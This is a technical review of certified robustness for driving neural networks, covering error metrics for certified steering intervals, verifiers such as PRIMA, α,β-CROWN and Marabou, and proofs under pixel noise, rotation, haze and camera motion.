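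Neither version bounds the error under attack. The formula is written for every perturbation up to size *r*, but its first term is only measured, with ten samples at each radius. The penalty, *K*, isn't a bound either. Rekavandi and colleagues describe it as arbitrarily large but set it to 1.5 m, although the tolerance in the same experiment is 5 m. A certified image may thus be metres off under attack without any penalty, while an image with no guarantee receives a penalty of 1.5 m. The α-smoothing experiments keep *K* at 1.5 m for three scenes, with a tolerance of 1 m in one and 5 m in the other two.

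The formula can be repaired for steering. If the network's output and the targets are both limited to ±25°, no error can exceed 50°. The repaired formula counts each certified frame as its error on the unaltered image plus the tolerance, and each uncertified frame as the full 50°. The three frames then count as 6°, 6° and 50°, which average 20.67°. This is a true upper bound, but it is more than twice the 9.67° that comes directly from the intervals.

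### Guarantees centred on the target and on the prediction

Centring the tolerance on the target instead of the prediction also changes which of the three frames pass. Frames A and B pass with a tolerance of 5° around the prediction, but only frame A passes with 5° around the target, because the low end of frame B's interval is 6° from its target.

Converting between the two requires only the error on the unaltered image, *e* = |*f*(*x*) − *y*|. If the output stays within δ of the prediction, it stays within δ + *e* of the target. If it stays within τ of the target, it stays within τ + *e* of the prediction. That is at most 2τ, because the prediction is also within τ of the target. The first conversion can be exact, as in Frame B, where 5° + 1° = 6°.

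A target-centred result is closer to what a safety argument needs because it includes the network's ordinary mistakes. But it can only describe recorded data. On the road there is no target, so a check on whether the car's current output is stable has to measure from the prediction. Zhang and Frank give this reason for centring their certificates on the prediction, and they use the true angle when they evaluate accuracy. It seems right to certify around the prediction and report the error against the target separately, so that readers can add the two.

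With smoothing, the tolerance could be centred on the original network's prediction or on that of the smoothed version, which would do the steering. The guarantee for α-smoothing centres it on the original network's output. Zhang and Frank object that this doesn't match how anyone would use the system. Suppose the original network outputs 9°, the smoothed one outputs 6°, and the tolerance is 5°. The accepted range runs from 4° to 14°, so under attack the smoothed output may fall by 2° or rise by 8° and still count as stable to within 5°. Rekavandi and colleagues use each input's recorded value *y* in their formal definition but then centre the accepted region on *f*(*x*) in their explanation, so it takes some care to tell which centre a given result uses.

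### What an average hides

Like the standard MAE, worst-case certified MAE doesn't reveal outliers, such as frame C's 20°. It does limit how common such frames can be. Because errors are never negative, the share of frames with a certified error of *t* or more is at most the average divided by *t*. This limit is weak, since the steering network's certified MAE of 10.17° would still allow half of the frames to have certified errors of 20.34°.

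The large values may cluster. Müller and colleagues observe that the certified intervals are much wider on frames with poor lighting or contrast than in good conditions, even though the network often still predicts well on them. In a test set recorded mostly in daylight, these frames would be averaged with many that have narrower intervals, but a car driving at dusk would meet them one after another.

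The average can also improve while the largest error gets worse. Suppose retraining changes the certified errors of the three frames from 3°, 6° and 20° to 1°, 2° and 25°. The average drops from 9.67° to 9.33°.

Research on classifiers has had a similar problem with its usual summary measure, the certified radius averaged over the test set. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. The radius depends on how often the network classifies noisy copies of an image correctly, and it climbs steeply as that share approaches 100%. With noise of standard deviation 1, going from 99% to 99.9% adds as much radius as going from 0% to 76%. Training methods with a better average did worse on hard images than plain training with noisy images. To test whether easy images drove the higher averages, Sun and colleagues removed the hard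 images from the training set and gave easy ones extra weight. This produced the best average radius yet reported on a standard image benchmark. They also prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any average radius, given enough noisy samples for the certificates. Of ten papers that claimed the best results with their own trained models, seven based the claim on this average alone.

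Worst-case certified MAE is less affected by this problem because a bad frame adds its full error to the sum. Frame C accounts for 20 of the 29 degrees. MAE among certified inputs is more affected because its sum leaves out bad frames. The mean certified radius in regression, which Zhang and Frank use to choose their noise level, has a similar problem, since large radii on easy inputs raise the mean and it doesn't show where the radius is small.

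The simplest way to report the tail is to give the maximum. Under the stated noise, no frame in this test set can have an error above 20°. That is a strong guarantee, but one loose interval can determine it. The attack on frame C found an error of only 9°, so the true worst case may be well under 20°. Adding frames also never lowers the maximum, which makes test sets of different sizes hard to compare.

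A high percentile is steadier than the maximum if there are enough frames. Müller and colleagues certified every twentieth of their 1,974 test images, or about 99. The 99th percentile of 99 values depends on the worst one or two, so it would be hardly steadier than the maximum. A 90th percentile would be steadier, but it would not measure how bad the worst nine or ten frames are.

The share of frames with a certified error within a tolerance is the closest to a requirement an engineer might write. In the example, one frame in three has a certified error within 5°, two in three within 10°, and all three within 20°. Because verifiers are incomplete, the real shares may be higher but can't be lower. A single share doesn't show how far the other frames exceed the tolerance, but a plot of the share against every tolerance does, and it takes no more computation once the intervals exist. The curve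 also shows the maximum and every percentile, and the area above it is the worst-case certified MAE. Similarly, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of a classifier's accuracy on noisy copies.

Even the full curve omits two things. Absolute error ignores direction, and in frame C the interval allows 20° too far left but only 6° too far right. On a road with oncoming traffic on one side and a verge on the other, those are different hazards, so it is worth keeping *l* − *y* and *u* − *y* separate. The curve also pools all driving conditions. Wong and colleagues split their results by the quantity of fuel, and found that for the ordinarily trained network the exact worst-case error averaged 125% in the lowest fifth of the range and 15% in the highest, against 46% overall. (Dividing by a small target inflates the low end.)

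They then trained another network to be robust only in the upper part of the range, from 0.6 to 1.0 of the maximum, where accuracy typically matters more. Its worst-case error over the whole range is 35.55%, compared with 16.51% for the network trained to be robust everywhere. In the top fifth of the range, the two networks have nearly equal worst-case errors, 9.03% and 9.05%, but the specialised network is more than twice as accurate on unaltered readings.

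## Proved bounds under pixel noise

A verifier finds a certified output interval by sending a set of images through the network at once. Under ℓ∞ pixel noise, this set is a box, because each of the 39,600 values in a DAVE-2 image may lie anywhere within ε of its recorded value. The layers stretch and fold the box into a shape too complicated to describe exactly, so most verifiers enclose it in a simpler one. A closer-fitting enclosure gives a narrower interval but takes longer to compute.

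### Intervals and straight lines

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, keeps a separate range for every number in the network. Let the values entering a layer have centre *c* and half-width *r*. If the layer multiplies them by weights *W* and adds *b*, the results have

$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where |*W*| is *W* with the minus signs removed. A ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the verifier applies it to both ends of each range and moves on to the next layer.

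These ranges don't show how the numbers vary together. For example, *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) is the absolute value of *x*, so *y* runs from 0 to 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Interval propagation gives each ReLU the range [0, 1] and adds the two ranges to get [0, 2], even though *y* could reach 2 only if *x* were 1 and −1 at the same time.

Linear relaxation avoids this by bounding each ReLU with straight lines that still depend on its input. If the input *z* runs from *l* to *u*, with zero in between, then

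$$\alpha z\;\le\;\text{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the bent graph, and the lower line may have any slope α from 0 to 1. If the range of *z* doesn't include zero, the ReLU is a straight line over that range, so no approximation is needed.

In the example, the upper lines are (*x* + 1)/2 and (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds them, the *x* terms cancel and leave 1, the exact maximum. For the minimum, using the same slope α in both lower lines gives α*x* − α*x* = 0, which is also exact. A slope of 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second would give a lower bound of *x*, and its smallest value, −1, is sound but too low. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for slopes that give tight bounds.

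For a full network, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how to work backwards from the output. To get an upper bound, the verifier replaces each ReLU in the last layer with its upper line where the ReLU pushes the output up, and with its lower line where it pushes the output down. It then does the same one layer earlier, and so on until only a linear function of the pixels remains, $a^\top x+b$. The largest value of that function over the box around an image $x_0$ is

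$$a^\top x_0+b+\varepsilon\sum_j|a_j|.$$

One such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient in training. But the lines for each ReLU depend on *l* and *u*, and the simple method that gives the tightest values for these repeats the backward pass for every ReLU, treating that ReLU as the output.

Slack can grow faster than the noise. Suppose a ReLU's input is 1 on the clean image. If noise can move it by 1 either way, the range is 0 to 2. The ReLU is a straight line over that range, so the relaxation is exact. If noise can move the input by 2, the range is −1 to 3, and the relaxation's upper line is 0.75 at an input of zero, where the ReLU's true output is 0. Doubling the noise can therefore introduce slack at units that had none, which widens the ranges passed to later layers.

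### Constraints on several units at once

Treating each ReLU separately loses information even with the best lines. Suppose a network computes

$$z=\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)-x.$$

The result is always 0, but the separate lines only prove that it lies between −½ and ½. At *x* = 0, for example, they allow the first ReLU to be ½ while the second is 0, although both are 0. Adding one constraint on the pair, ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) = *x*, makes the bound exact.

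PRIMA, a verifier by Müller and colleagues, finds joint constraints automatically. It sorts a layer's units into many small overlapping groups, usually of three. For each group, it bounds the inputs individually and in combination, which preserves relationships such as two inputs always summing to zero. It then divides the group's input region according to which inputs are positive. Each ReLU is linear on each piece, so PRIMA can describe the pieces exactly. It computes a convex shape that encloses all the pieces, and the faces of that shape are the joint constraints. A linear-programming solver then finds the largest and smallest network outputs that satisfy the constraints from every group.

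In a case study on groups of three ReLUs, PRIMA's shapes had about 5% more volume than the tightest convex shapes, while treating each ReLU separately gave shapes with about four times the volume. PRIMA also computed its constraints around 200 times faster than an exact method.

Joint constraints help most when combined with other refinements. In a test on 100 handwritten digits, a small network classified 99 correctly, but attacks had found counterexamples for nine of those, leaving 90 that a verifier might certify. The verifier certified 21 with separate constraints and 28 with joint constraints. Recomputing each unit's range with a linear program raised these totals to 27 and 45. Adding exact encodings of some layers raised the joint-constraint total to 60, but took 189 seconds per image, compared with less than 3 for the simplest version.

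### Splitting the problem

Branch-and-bound divides a hard case into easier ones. In the example with *z*, the verifier can treat *x* ≤ 0 and *x* ≥ 0 separately. Both ReLUs are linear on each half, so ordinary linear relaxation proves that *z* = 0 in both. For a steering angle, the upper bound over the whole set is the highest of the upper bounds over the pieces. This bound remains valid if the computation stops early, though it may be looser.

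How to split depends on the number of inputs. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, bounded small steering networks over blends of two images, where a single number sets the strength of the blend. They cut that number's range into 16 pieces and bounded each separately. With only four pieces, one bound exceeded their tolerance by 7%. Optimising the slopes instead took far longer and gained almost nothing.

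Splitting the input range is impractical for pixel noise, because halving the range of each DAVE-2 pixel value just once would produce 2 to the power 39,600 boxes. Verifiers for images usually split on ReLUs instead, treating negative and positive inputs to a unit as separate cases. Thirty undecided ReLUs can still produce about a billion cases, although a verifier can drop a case as soon as its bound is good enough.

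Neither splitting nor joint constraints works better on every network. Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA, which uses joint constraints, with β-CROWN, which splits on ReLUs, on 100 images for each of two classifiers. On the smaller network, PRIMA certified 53 images and β-CROWN certified 43. On the larger one, PRIMA certified 43 and β-CROWN certified 46.

The proofs behind these methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a program can report a false guarantee even when its method is sound. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a benchmark aimed at rounding errors on which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong. Müller and colleagues also limited their comparison with β-CROWN because they couldn't run its public version on some networks without soundness problems.

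### A full-size steering network

Müller and colleagues applied PRIMA to a DAVE steering network with 107,032 neurons and over 27 million connections. They trained it adversarially on 31,834 frames from the Udacity drives: an attack altered each image, and the network learned to give the recorded angle anyway. Labels for the official test drive were no longer available, so they held out another drive of 1,974 frames and verified every twentieth.

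The comparison is between PRIMA and GPUPoly, a much faster verifier that bounds each ReLU separately and runs on a graphics processor. The network's mean absolute error (MAE) on the unaltered frames is 7.37°.

| Change allowed per pixel value | Verifier | MAE under attack | Worst-case certified MAE | Mean interval width | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | GPUPoly | 9.41° | 10.35° | 5.75° | 1.55 |
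| 1/255 | PRIMA | 9.41° | 10.17° | 5.30° | 154.2 |
| 2/255 | GPUPoly | 11.46° | 18.35° | 19.63° | 2.41 |
| 2/255 | PRIMA | 11.46° | 17.05° | 17.03° | 239.5 |

At both noise levels, PRIMA closes about a fifth of the gap between GPUPoly's bound and the error found by the attack, but takes about 100 times as long as GPUPoly. Verifying all 1,974 frames at 2/255 would take PRIMA five and a half days, compared with 80 minutes for GPUPoly. At 1/255, PRIMA reduces the certified MAE by only 0.18°, so GPUPoly is the sensible choice unless a requirement falls between the two bounds.

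The remaining gap at 2/255, between an MAE of 11.46° under attack and a certified bound of 17.05°, could come from loose bounds or from a weak attack, and the table doesn't show which. Doubling the noise from 1/255 to 2/255 almost exactly doubles the attack's increase over the standard MAE, from 2.04° to 4.09°. The certified increase grows about three and a half times, from 2.80° to 9.68°. If the true worst-case increase also roughly doubles, it is at most 5.6° at 2/255, for an MAE of at most about 13°. Most of the gap would then come from loose bounds. This is an extrapolation and not a proof, because the network's output might change sharply under noise patterns that the attack didn't find.

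The intervals are also wider in poor light, although Müller and colleagues illustrate this with only two frames and don't report separate averages. The intervals probably widen because the same noise is larger relative to the contrast the network relies on. Changing the brightness of a lane marking and the asphalt by two levels each can change the difference between them by up to four levels. That is 4% of a 100-level difference, but 40% of a 10-level difference at dusk. If this explanation is right, attacks should also cause larger errors in poor light, and better verifiers alone wouldn't narrow these intervals to their daytime width.

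A 2/255 box may not cover random sensor noise, which has no sharp upper limit. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one brightness level, independently for each value, about 1,800 of the 39,600 values in a typical frame will fall outside the box, so the certificate won't apply to that frame. With a standard deviation of 0.4 levels, nearly 98% of noisy frames lie entirely inside. The box also contains finely coordinated patterns that random noise would practically never produce, and the attack searches for these patterns. A pixel certificate therefore applies to sensor noise only when ε is large compared with the noise, and at that ε it mostly guards against images that sensor noise would never create.

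### Training for tighter bounds

Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack, but it doesn't directly reward narrow intervals. Certified training rewards them directly by computing bounds for the training images at each step and minimising the largest loss those bounds allow. Wong and colleagues trained their fuel sensor this way.

Most of the later methods are for classifiers. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, note that interval propagation works better in training than tighter relaxations do because its loss is better behaved. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) points out, however, that interval propagation is too loose to certify networks with ordinary training. Training on the intervals changes the network so that the method gives useful bounds.

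Training with certified bounds reduces accuracy. The rule *r*′ = |*W*|*r* counts every weight at full size, including those whose effects would cancel in practice, so training shrinks weights that the network could have used. One of Müller and colleagues' image classifiers was trained with certified bounds and has 107,496 neurons, slightly more than the steering network. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, PRIMA took only 1.9 seconds per image and found either a certificate or a counterexample for every correctly classified image. But the network classified only 290 of 1,000 images correctly. An adversarially trained network with 62,464 neurons classified 631 correctly on the same dataset, though PRIMA left 68 of those undecided at 2/255.

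Hybrid methods aim for something in between. Some minimise a weighted mix,

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{loss under attack}+\lambda\times\text{loss the intervals allow},$$

with λ between 0 and 1, then verify the finished network with branch-and-bound. For a steering frame with an error of 3° under attack and an interval bound of 9°, λ = 0.25 would give a training loss of 4.5°. According to De Palma and colleagues, such mixtures produce the best certified results for classifiers. Steering is a natural place to try them because DAVE is shallow by current standards and the loss has a simple form. So far, though, the main results for full-size steering networks come from adversarial training alone.

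Certificates can vary greatly between training runs, even when the method is fixed. Le and Cao trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. The classifiers' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but their certified share under pixel changes of up to 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

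A certificate holds for the network and images it covers, even if training with another seed would have given a different result. But Le and Cao warn against choosing the seed with the best score, since it may not do as well on other images. Scores on two halves of the digit test agreed closely, but scores on photographs of Mars agreed only weakly. Müller and colleagues report one trained steering network, so retraining it might noticeably change the 17.05° figure. An average error may vary less than a count of passes, which can change sharply when many images are close to the threshold.

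### A parking agent with lidar

Exact verification is more practical for networks with fewer inputs. Marabou, an open-source verifier, turns a network and a description of its output into constraints, then searches for an input that satisfies them all. Users usually describe an output they want to rule out. Marabou returns "SAT" with an input that produces that output, or "UNSAT" if no permitted input does.

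In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied Marabou to an agent that had learned to park by trial and error in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The agent uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. Its network receives 61 beam readings from each of five successive moments, about 300 values in total, plus some vehicle signals. It outputs throttle, brake, steering and reverse commands. The agent parks successfully about 96% of the time.

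The team chose three situations with a risk of collision and described two dangerous actions for each. For example, with a car on either side of the parking space, the agent should not accelerate hard while steering sharply left or right. Marabou returned "UNSAT" for all six actions.

This establishes less than it seems to, because each query used a single recorded observation, and running the network once on that observation gives the same answer. The descriptions are also narrow. "Accelerate hard" means a throttle of at least 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, so accelerating towards the neighbouring car at a throttle of 0.85 wouldn't count as a violation.

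Bellotti and colleagues sampled 1,000 noisy versions of the input at each noise level. In one test, the agent took the dangerous action in 11% of cases. At higher noise levels, violations usually became rarer because the agent more often stayed where it was. These tests are useful, but they don't rule out a dangerous action for some other noisy reading. Ruling that out would require a query in which every reading can vary within a range, which the team leaves to future work. The steering network therefore has the stronger guarantee, even though the lidar network has less than a hundredth as many inputs as DAVE-2.

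### Newer verifiers on driving networks

Bukhari and colleagues found α,β-CROWN unsuitable for regression without modification, but it now has a command that returns lower and upper bounds on a continuous output. Li and colleagues demonstrate this command on a small network that predicts how a system changes over time.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran α,β-CROWN on two steering networks for CARLA, one that followed NVIDIA's design and ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network. Proving that the steering always had the correct sign took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds with bounds on each of the 5,120 pixels. Replacing the pixels with eight numbers, from which a second network (a decoder) generates the image, cut the time to 0.4–0.7 seconds in most cases.

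Both versions give a weaker guarantee than a tight output interval would. A network that should steer 2° left satisfies the sign property even if it steers 20° left. The faster version also covers only images that the decoder can generate, and a camera image with ordinary pixel noise is unlikely to be exactly one of them.

Networks with certified bounds on the size of the steering change have not grown much. Ghalan and colleagues verified four networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, the largest of which is slightly smaller than the one Müller and colleagues verified in 2022. The four were trained to imitate a larger PilotNet-style network with about 107,000 ReLUs, which Ghalan and colleagues did not verify. They explain that larger networks take more computation to verify. But GPUPoly could bound a network of that size in seconds, so loose bounds may be the greater difficulty. In Ghalan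 and colleagues' tests, adding depth without changing the number of neurons made the certified bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide.

None of these studies repeats the 2022 experiment with a newer verifier, so they can't show how far its 17.05° figure would fall today. Progress on larger driving networks has partly come from verifying only part of each network. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues) deals with perception networks for driving, which can have millions of neurons. It concentrates on the layers near the output and uses assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves a property of one part of a system on the assumption that its inputs meet a stated condition. The result applies to the whole network only if that condition holds.

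Ghalan and colleagues think the choice of perturbation set now limits verification more than the algorithms do. If nightfall darkens one patch of road from 0.8 to 0.1 on the brightness scale, an ℓ∞ box around the daytime image needs an ε of at least 0.7 to include the night image. That is nearly 90 times the 2/255 at which PRIMA's bounds were already loose. Such a box would also include images of almost pure static, which no camera would record on a road. A verifier that had to cover all of them could not prove anything useful about driving at night.

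## Proved bounds under rotation, lighting and other named image changes

Haze changes every pixel in an image, but a single number can describe how thick it is. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, mix each pixel with a haze colour *C*:

$$x'_j=(1-h)\,x_j+h\,C,\qquad 0\le h\le h_{\max}.$$

Suppose a lane marking has a brightness of 0.8, the asphalt 0.3, and white haze (*C* = 1) of up to 30% covers the scene. The thickest haze raises the marking to 0.86 and the asphalt to 0.51, shrinking the difference between them from 0.5 to 0.35. As with nightfall, an ℓ∞ set large enough to include this hazy image (an ε of at least 0.21) also contains many other images, including some in which the difference is only 0.08 and the marking has nearly vanished.

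A verifier can treat the haze level *h* as a single input shared by all the pixels, so that it checks only images the haze formula can produce. Paterson and colleagues did this by adding the formula to Marabou's constraints, and tested small classifiers for speed-limit signs. On one sign, pixel noise of 0.002 was enough to change one network's label, while a second network kept its label with noise up to 0.006. The first network tolerated more haze, however, keeping its label up to *h* = 0.62, compared with 0.53 for the second.

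They also searched for each haze threshold by ordinary testing, halving the range at every step. Testing and proof gave the same threshold on all 30 images where they ran both. When only one parameter varies, a proof may therefore add little to a careful test except the assurance that no failure occurs between the values tested.

A certificate for "25% contrast" needs to state its formula, because the same name can refer to different perturbation sets. Yang and colleagues raise contrast by 25% by multiplying every pixel by 1.25, which brightens a dark pixel from 0.2 to 0.25. Paterson and colleagues instead stretch values away from mid-grey, so the same increase darkens that pixel to 0.125.

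### Rotation over a range of angles

Rotation is harder to bound than haze because pixels move. Certified Geometric Training, which Yang and colleagues first posted in 2022, handles rotation, translation, scaling, shear, contrast and brightness, separately or combined. To fill the pixel at position (*u*, *v*), measured from the image centre, a rotation by φ looks up the original image at

$$u'=u\cos\varphi+v\sin\varphi,\qquad v'=v\cos\varphi-u\sin\varphi.$$

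At the side of a DAVE-2 image, *u* is about 100, so a 2° rotation moves the lookup point by about 3.5 pixels. The point usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones, and each weight is

$$(1-\text{horizontal distance})\times(1-\text{vertical distance}).$$

If φ can take any value in a range, the coordinates and the weights become ranges too. Yang and colleagues work through a 3×3 image that may shrink or grow by 2%. The corner pixel, with a value of 0.55, keeps a weight between 0.96 and 1. Its three neighbours have values of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49, with weights of up to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.0004. Adding the weighted values with interval arithmetic gives a range from 0.53 to 0.57. The upper bound is too high because interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent. The true value never exceeds 0.55, since the neighbours are all darker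 and the four weights never sum to more than 1.

This slack grows with the range of angles, so the verifier cuts the range into slices. For driving images, each slice was 0.001° wide, giving 4,000 slices between −2° and 2°. Within a slice, each pixel's brightness range averaged about a fifth of a level and was about one level at most. The verifier sends each slice through the network by interval propagation and reports the smallest interval that contains all the results. If three slices gave 4.0° to 5.1°, 4.6° to 5.8° and 5.5° to 6.3°, the certified output interval would be 4.0° to 6.3°.

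The whole computation took 0.11 seconds per driving image. The interpolation weights depend on the rotation and the image size but not on the picture, so the program computes them once and reuses them for every image. It also skips the weights that are zero, typically more than 99% of them. But a second parameter, also divided into 4,000 slices, would make 16 million combinations, and at the same speed each image would take more than seven minutes.

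### Training on both ends of the interval

A verifier this fast can run inside the training loop. At each step, training picks one random angle for a whole batch of images and computes each image's output interval [*l*, *u*] for a narrow slice around that angle. With *ŷ* the prediction at that angle and *y* the target, the loss is

$$\kappa(\hat y-y)^2+(1-\kappa)\,\frac{(l-y)^2+(u-y)^2}{2}.$$

The weight κ falls from 1, which is ordinary training, to 0.5 while the slice widens from zero to 0.004°. The fraction equals the squared distance from the interval's midpoint to the target plus the square of the interval's half-width. For a target of 5° and an interval from 4° to 8°, the midpoint is 6° and the half-width is 2°, so the fraction is 1² + 2² = 5. Training can therefore lower the loss by centring the interval on the target or narrowing it. Unlike Cheng's loss, this one has no tolerance,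 so training keeps pushing both ends inwards.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on the Udacity data with NVIDIA's original steering architecture. The only transformation was rotation by up to 2° in either direction. All three networks in the comparison were trained on rotated images, and one also used dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting.

| Training | Standard MAE | Certified MAE, as Yang and colleagues define it | Mean interval width |
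|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Ordinary with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| Certified Geometric Training | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

For the ordinarily trained networks, the intervals cover nearly the whole range from −90° to 90°, so they are little help in judging how those networks behave when the camera tilts. GPUPoly's intervals averaged under 6° when every pixel could change by one full brightness level in either direction, although that network was adversarially trained. Most of the 180° is therefore probably slack from interval propagation. The comparison doesn't report error under attack, which would have shown whether this is so. Measuring it would have taken little computation, because running the network at a few thousand angles gives a good estimate of the true worst case.

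Certified training also improved accuracy over ordinary training, which Yang and colleagues attribute to reduced overfitting. But dropout alone improved accuracy more, so the results don't show that a network can have the guarantee without losing accuracy.

The 8.05° figure can understate the worst-case certified MAE because Yang and colleagues average the errors at the lower and upper ends of the intervals separately, then report the larger average. For the three frames in the earlier example, the lower ends are off by 2°, 6° and 20° and the upper ends by 3°, 2° and 6°. Their method gives 9.33°, whereas averaging the worse end of each frame's interval gives 9.67°. The difference can be larger when some intervals stretch to the left of the target and others to the right. For the Udacity network, the worst-case certified MAE is between 8.05° and 10.79°, the sum of the standard MAE and the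 mean interval width. Even 10.79° would be a strong result, but it would apply only to rotation.

### A rotated picture and a tilted camera

If a camera rolls about its viewing axis, the picture rotates. Yang and colleagues crop each 640×480 frame to 640×280 and then resize it to 200×66, which shrinks the height more than the width. Their wording suggests that they rotate the image after resizing it, in which case the result differs from what a rolling camera would record. A real 2° roll would look like a rotation of about 1.5° at the sides of the resized image and about 2.7° at the top and bottom, so no single angle in the certified range reproduces it. Rotating before resizing would remove the mismatch, and a verifier could include the resizing step fairly easily because it only averages pixels.

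Rotated images also differ from real camera images at the edges, because by default the program fills the corners that a rotation exposes with black, where a real camera would see more of the scene. Yang and colleagues answer that their algorithm works with any padding, such as repeating the border pixels. The choice of padding can matter. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) considered sideways camera turns of up to 2.5° for an image classifier. They certified 34% of images with black padding and 42% with repeated or mirrored borders.

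Turning a camera sideways (yaw) or tipping it up and down (pitch) produces a perspective change, which no combination of rotation, scaling and shear reproduces. For a camera with focal length *f*, measured in pixels, the formula that Durand and colleagues derive for a yaw of ψ simplifies to

$$u'=f\tan\!\left(\psi+\arctan\frac{u}{f}\right).$$

With *f* = 100 in an image 200 pixels wide, a 2° yaw moves the lookup point by 3.5 pixels at the centre and 7.2 pixels at the edge. Sliding the picture sideways would move both points by the same amount.

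Durand and colleagues use such formulas to prove bounds. They follow one pixel's value as the camera moves, fit straight lines just above and below the curve at sample points, and calculate a limit on the curve's slope. If the slope is at most 2 per degree and the samples are 0.1° apart, the value between two samples can't exceed the higher of them by more than 0.2. They then shift the lines outwards far enough to guarantee that the curve stays between them, even between samples. Because the lines still depend on the camera angle, the verifier keeps some of the information about how pixels change together, which plain intervals lose.

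They tested only classifiers. For a network that recognises small photographs, they certified 69% of images under a roll of up to 5°, but only 10% under pitch and 7% under yaw. For a network that tells pilots whether a runway is visible, they certified 1% of images under rotations of 1°. When the camera changes position, the method assumes that the scene is flat and that nothing blocks the view. A road surface roughly fits this assumption, but parked cars don't. If the camera only turns, the formula holds for any scene, provided the engineer has corrected for lens distortion.

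It is also not always clear which image changes a steering network should ignore. The camera on a car that points 2° too far left records almost the same image as one that has slipped 2° in its mount on a well-aligned car. Only the misaligned car needs a steering correction, but a single image isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. NVIDIA trained DAVE-2 to correct its steering in response to such views, so a proof that yaw doesn't change its output would show that it hadn't learned to do so.

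Shear raises the same problem. Durand and colleagues show that moving the camera sideways shears the image of a flat surface. For a level camera 1.5 m above the road, a 2% shear equals a sideways shift of 3 cm. A tight bound on the steering change is harmless at that size, but at 30 cm it would mean the car doesn't react to drifting in its lane. Tight bounds make more sense for roll, pitch and lighting, because these usually leave the correct steering angle nearly unchanged.

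### Replacing the pixels with a learned code

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses snow as an example of an image change that is hard to describe with a formula, and proposes defining the perturbation set with a generative model trained on examples. Parameshwaran and Wang apply a similar idea to steering in a framework they call SEVIN.

The eight numbers that replace the pixels come from a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of trained networks. The encoder compresses an 80×64 grey image into an eight-number code, and the decoder turns the code back into a picture. The space of these codes is called the latent space. Parameshwaran and Wang group the codes by the steering value of each image, for example all those between 0.1 and 0.4. They sample codes from the group and form the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the samples, which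 they can enlarge slightly to allow for variations. They then attach the decoder to the steering network, so that codes go in and steering values come out, and use α,β-CROWN to bound the output over the whole hull.

Two of the five properties are safety specifications, which require that codes for left turns never produce a right turn, and vice versa. The other three are performance specifications, which require the output to stay in the range that defines the group (−0.4 to −0.1, −0.1 to 0.1, or 0.1 to 0.4). Both the NVIDIA-style network and ResNet18 satisfied all five on clean images, and each check took 0.4 to 0.8 seconds.

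To cover changes in the image, Parameshwaran and Wang trained new autoencoders on altered images. The NVIDIA-style network then failed the specification for 0.1 to 0.4 when brightness varied between 80% and 120% of the original, and again between 60% and 140%. With motion blur, the table of results and the text disagree. According to the table, the network passed at blur widths of 1 to 2 pixels and failed at 3 to 4, but the text describes a failure at both levels. ResNet18 passed everything up to the 60–140% brightness range and failed two specifications, including a safety one, at 50–150%. (These results use "UNSAT" for a specification that fails, whereas in the Marabou parking study it meant that no violation exists.)

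A failure may not be the steering network's fault. Parameshwaran and Wang argue that every code in a hull belongs to the same steering group as the codes that span it, but they assume this more than they prove it. Averaging the codes of two different bends that both call for a steering value of 0.2 might produce a picture of a nearly straight road. A network that steered correctly on that picture would violate the specification. Checking for this would require decoding the violating code and looking at the image, which the published results don't include.

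### Images the decoder cannot produce

A pass covers only the images that the decoder generates from the hull. Parameshwaran and Wang prove that bounding the combined network over the codes is equivalent to bounding the steering network over the decoded images, which follows almost from the definition. They then extend this result to the original camera images, but the decoder can't reproduce most of those images exactly from a code of only eight numbers.

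The method explicitly assumes that replacing an image with its reconstruction changes the steering output by no more than a small amount, ideally about 1% of the output. This is a sensible way to extend the bound to real images. If the assumption holds for a camera image whose code lies in the hull, widening the certified interval by that amount covers the image. The change can be measured, but only on images already collected. For a new image, such as one with a shadow unlike any in the training data, the assumption is a prediction about how two neural networks will behave, and verification was supposed to replace such predictions.

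The code also has to lie in the hull. Parameshwaran and Wang sample codes within two standard deviations of the group's mean and acknowledge that the hull therefore doesn't cover the whole group. If the eight numbers in a code vary independently with equal spread, and distance means straight-line distance, as in their formula, only about one code in seven is that close to the mean. A larger hull would include more codes, but also more that may decode to pictures unlike anything on the road.

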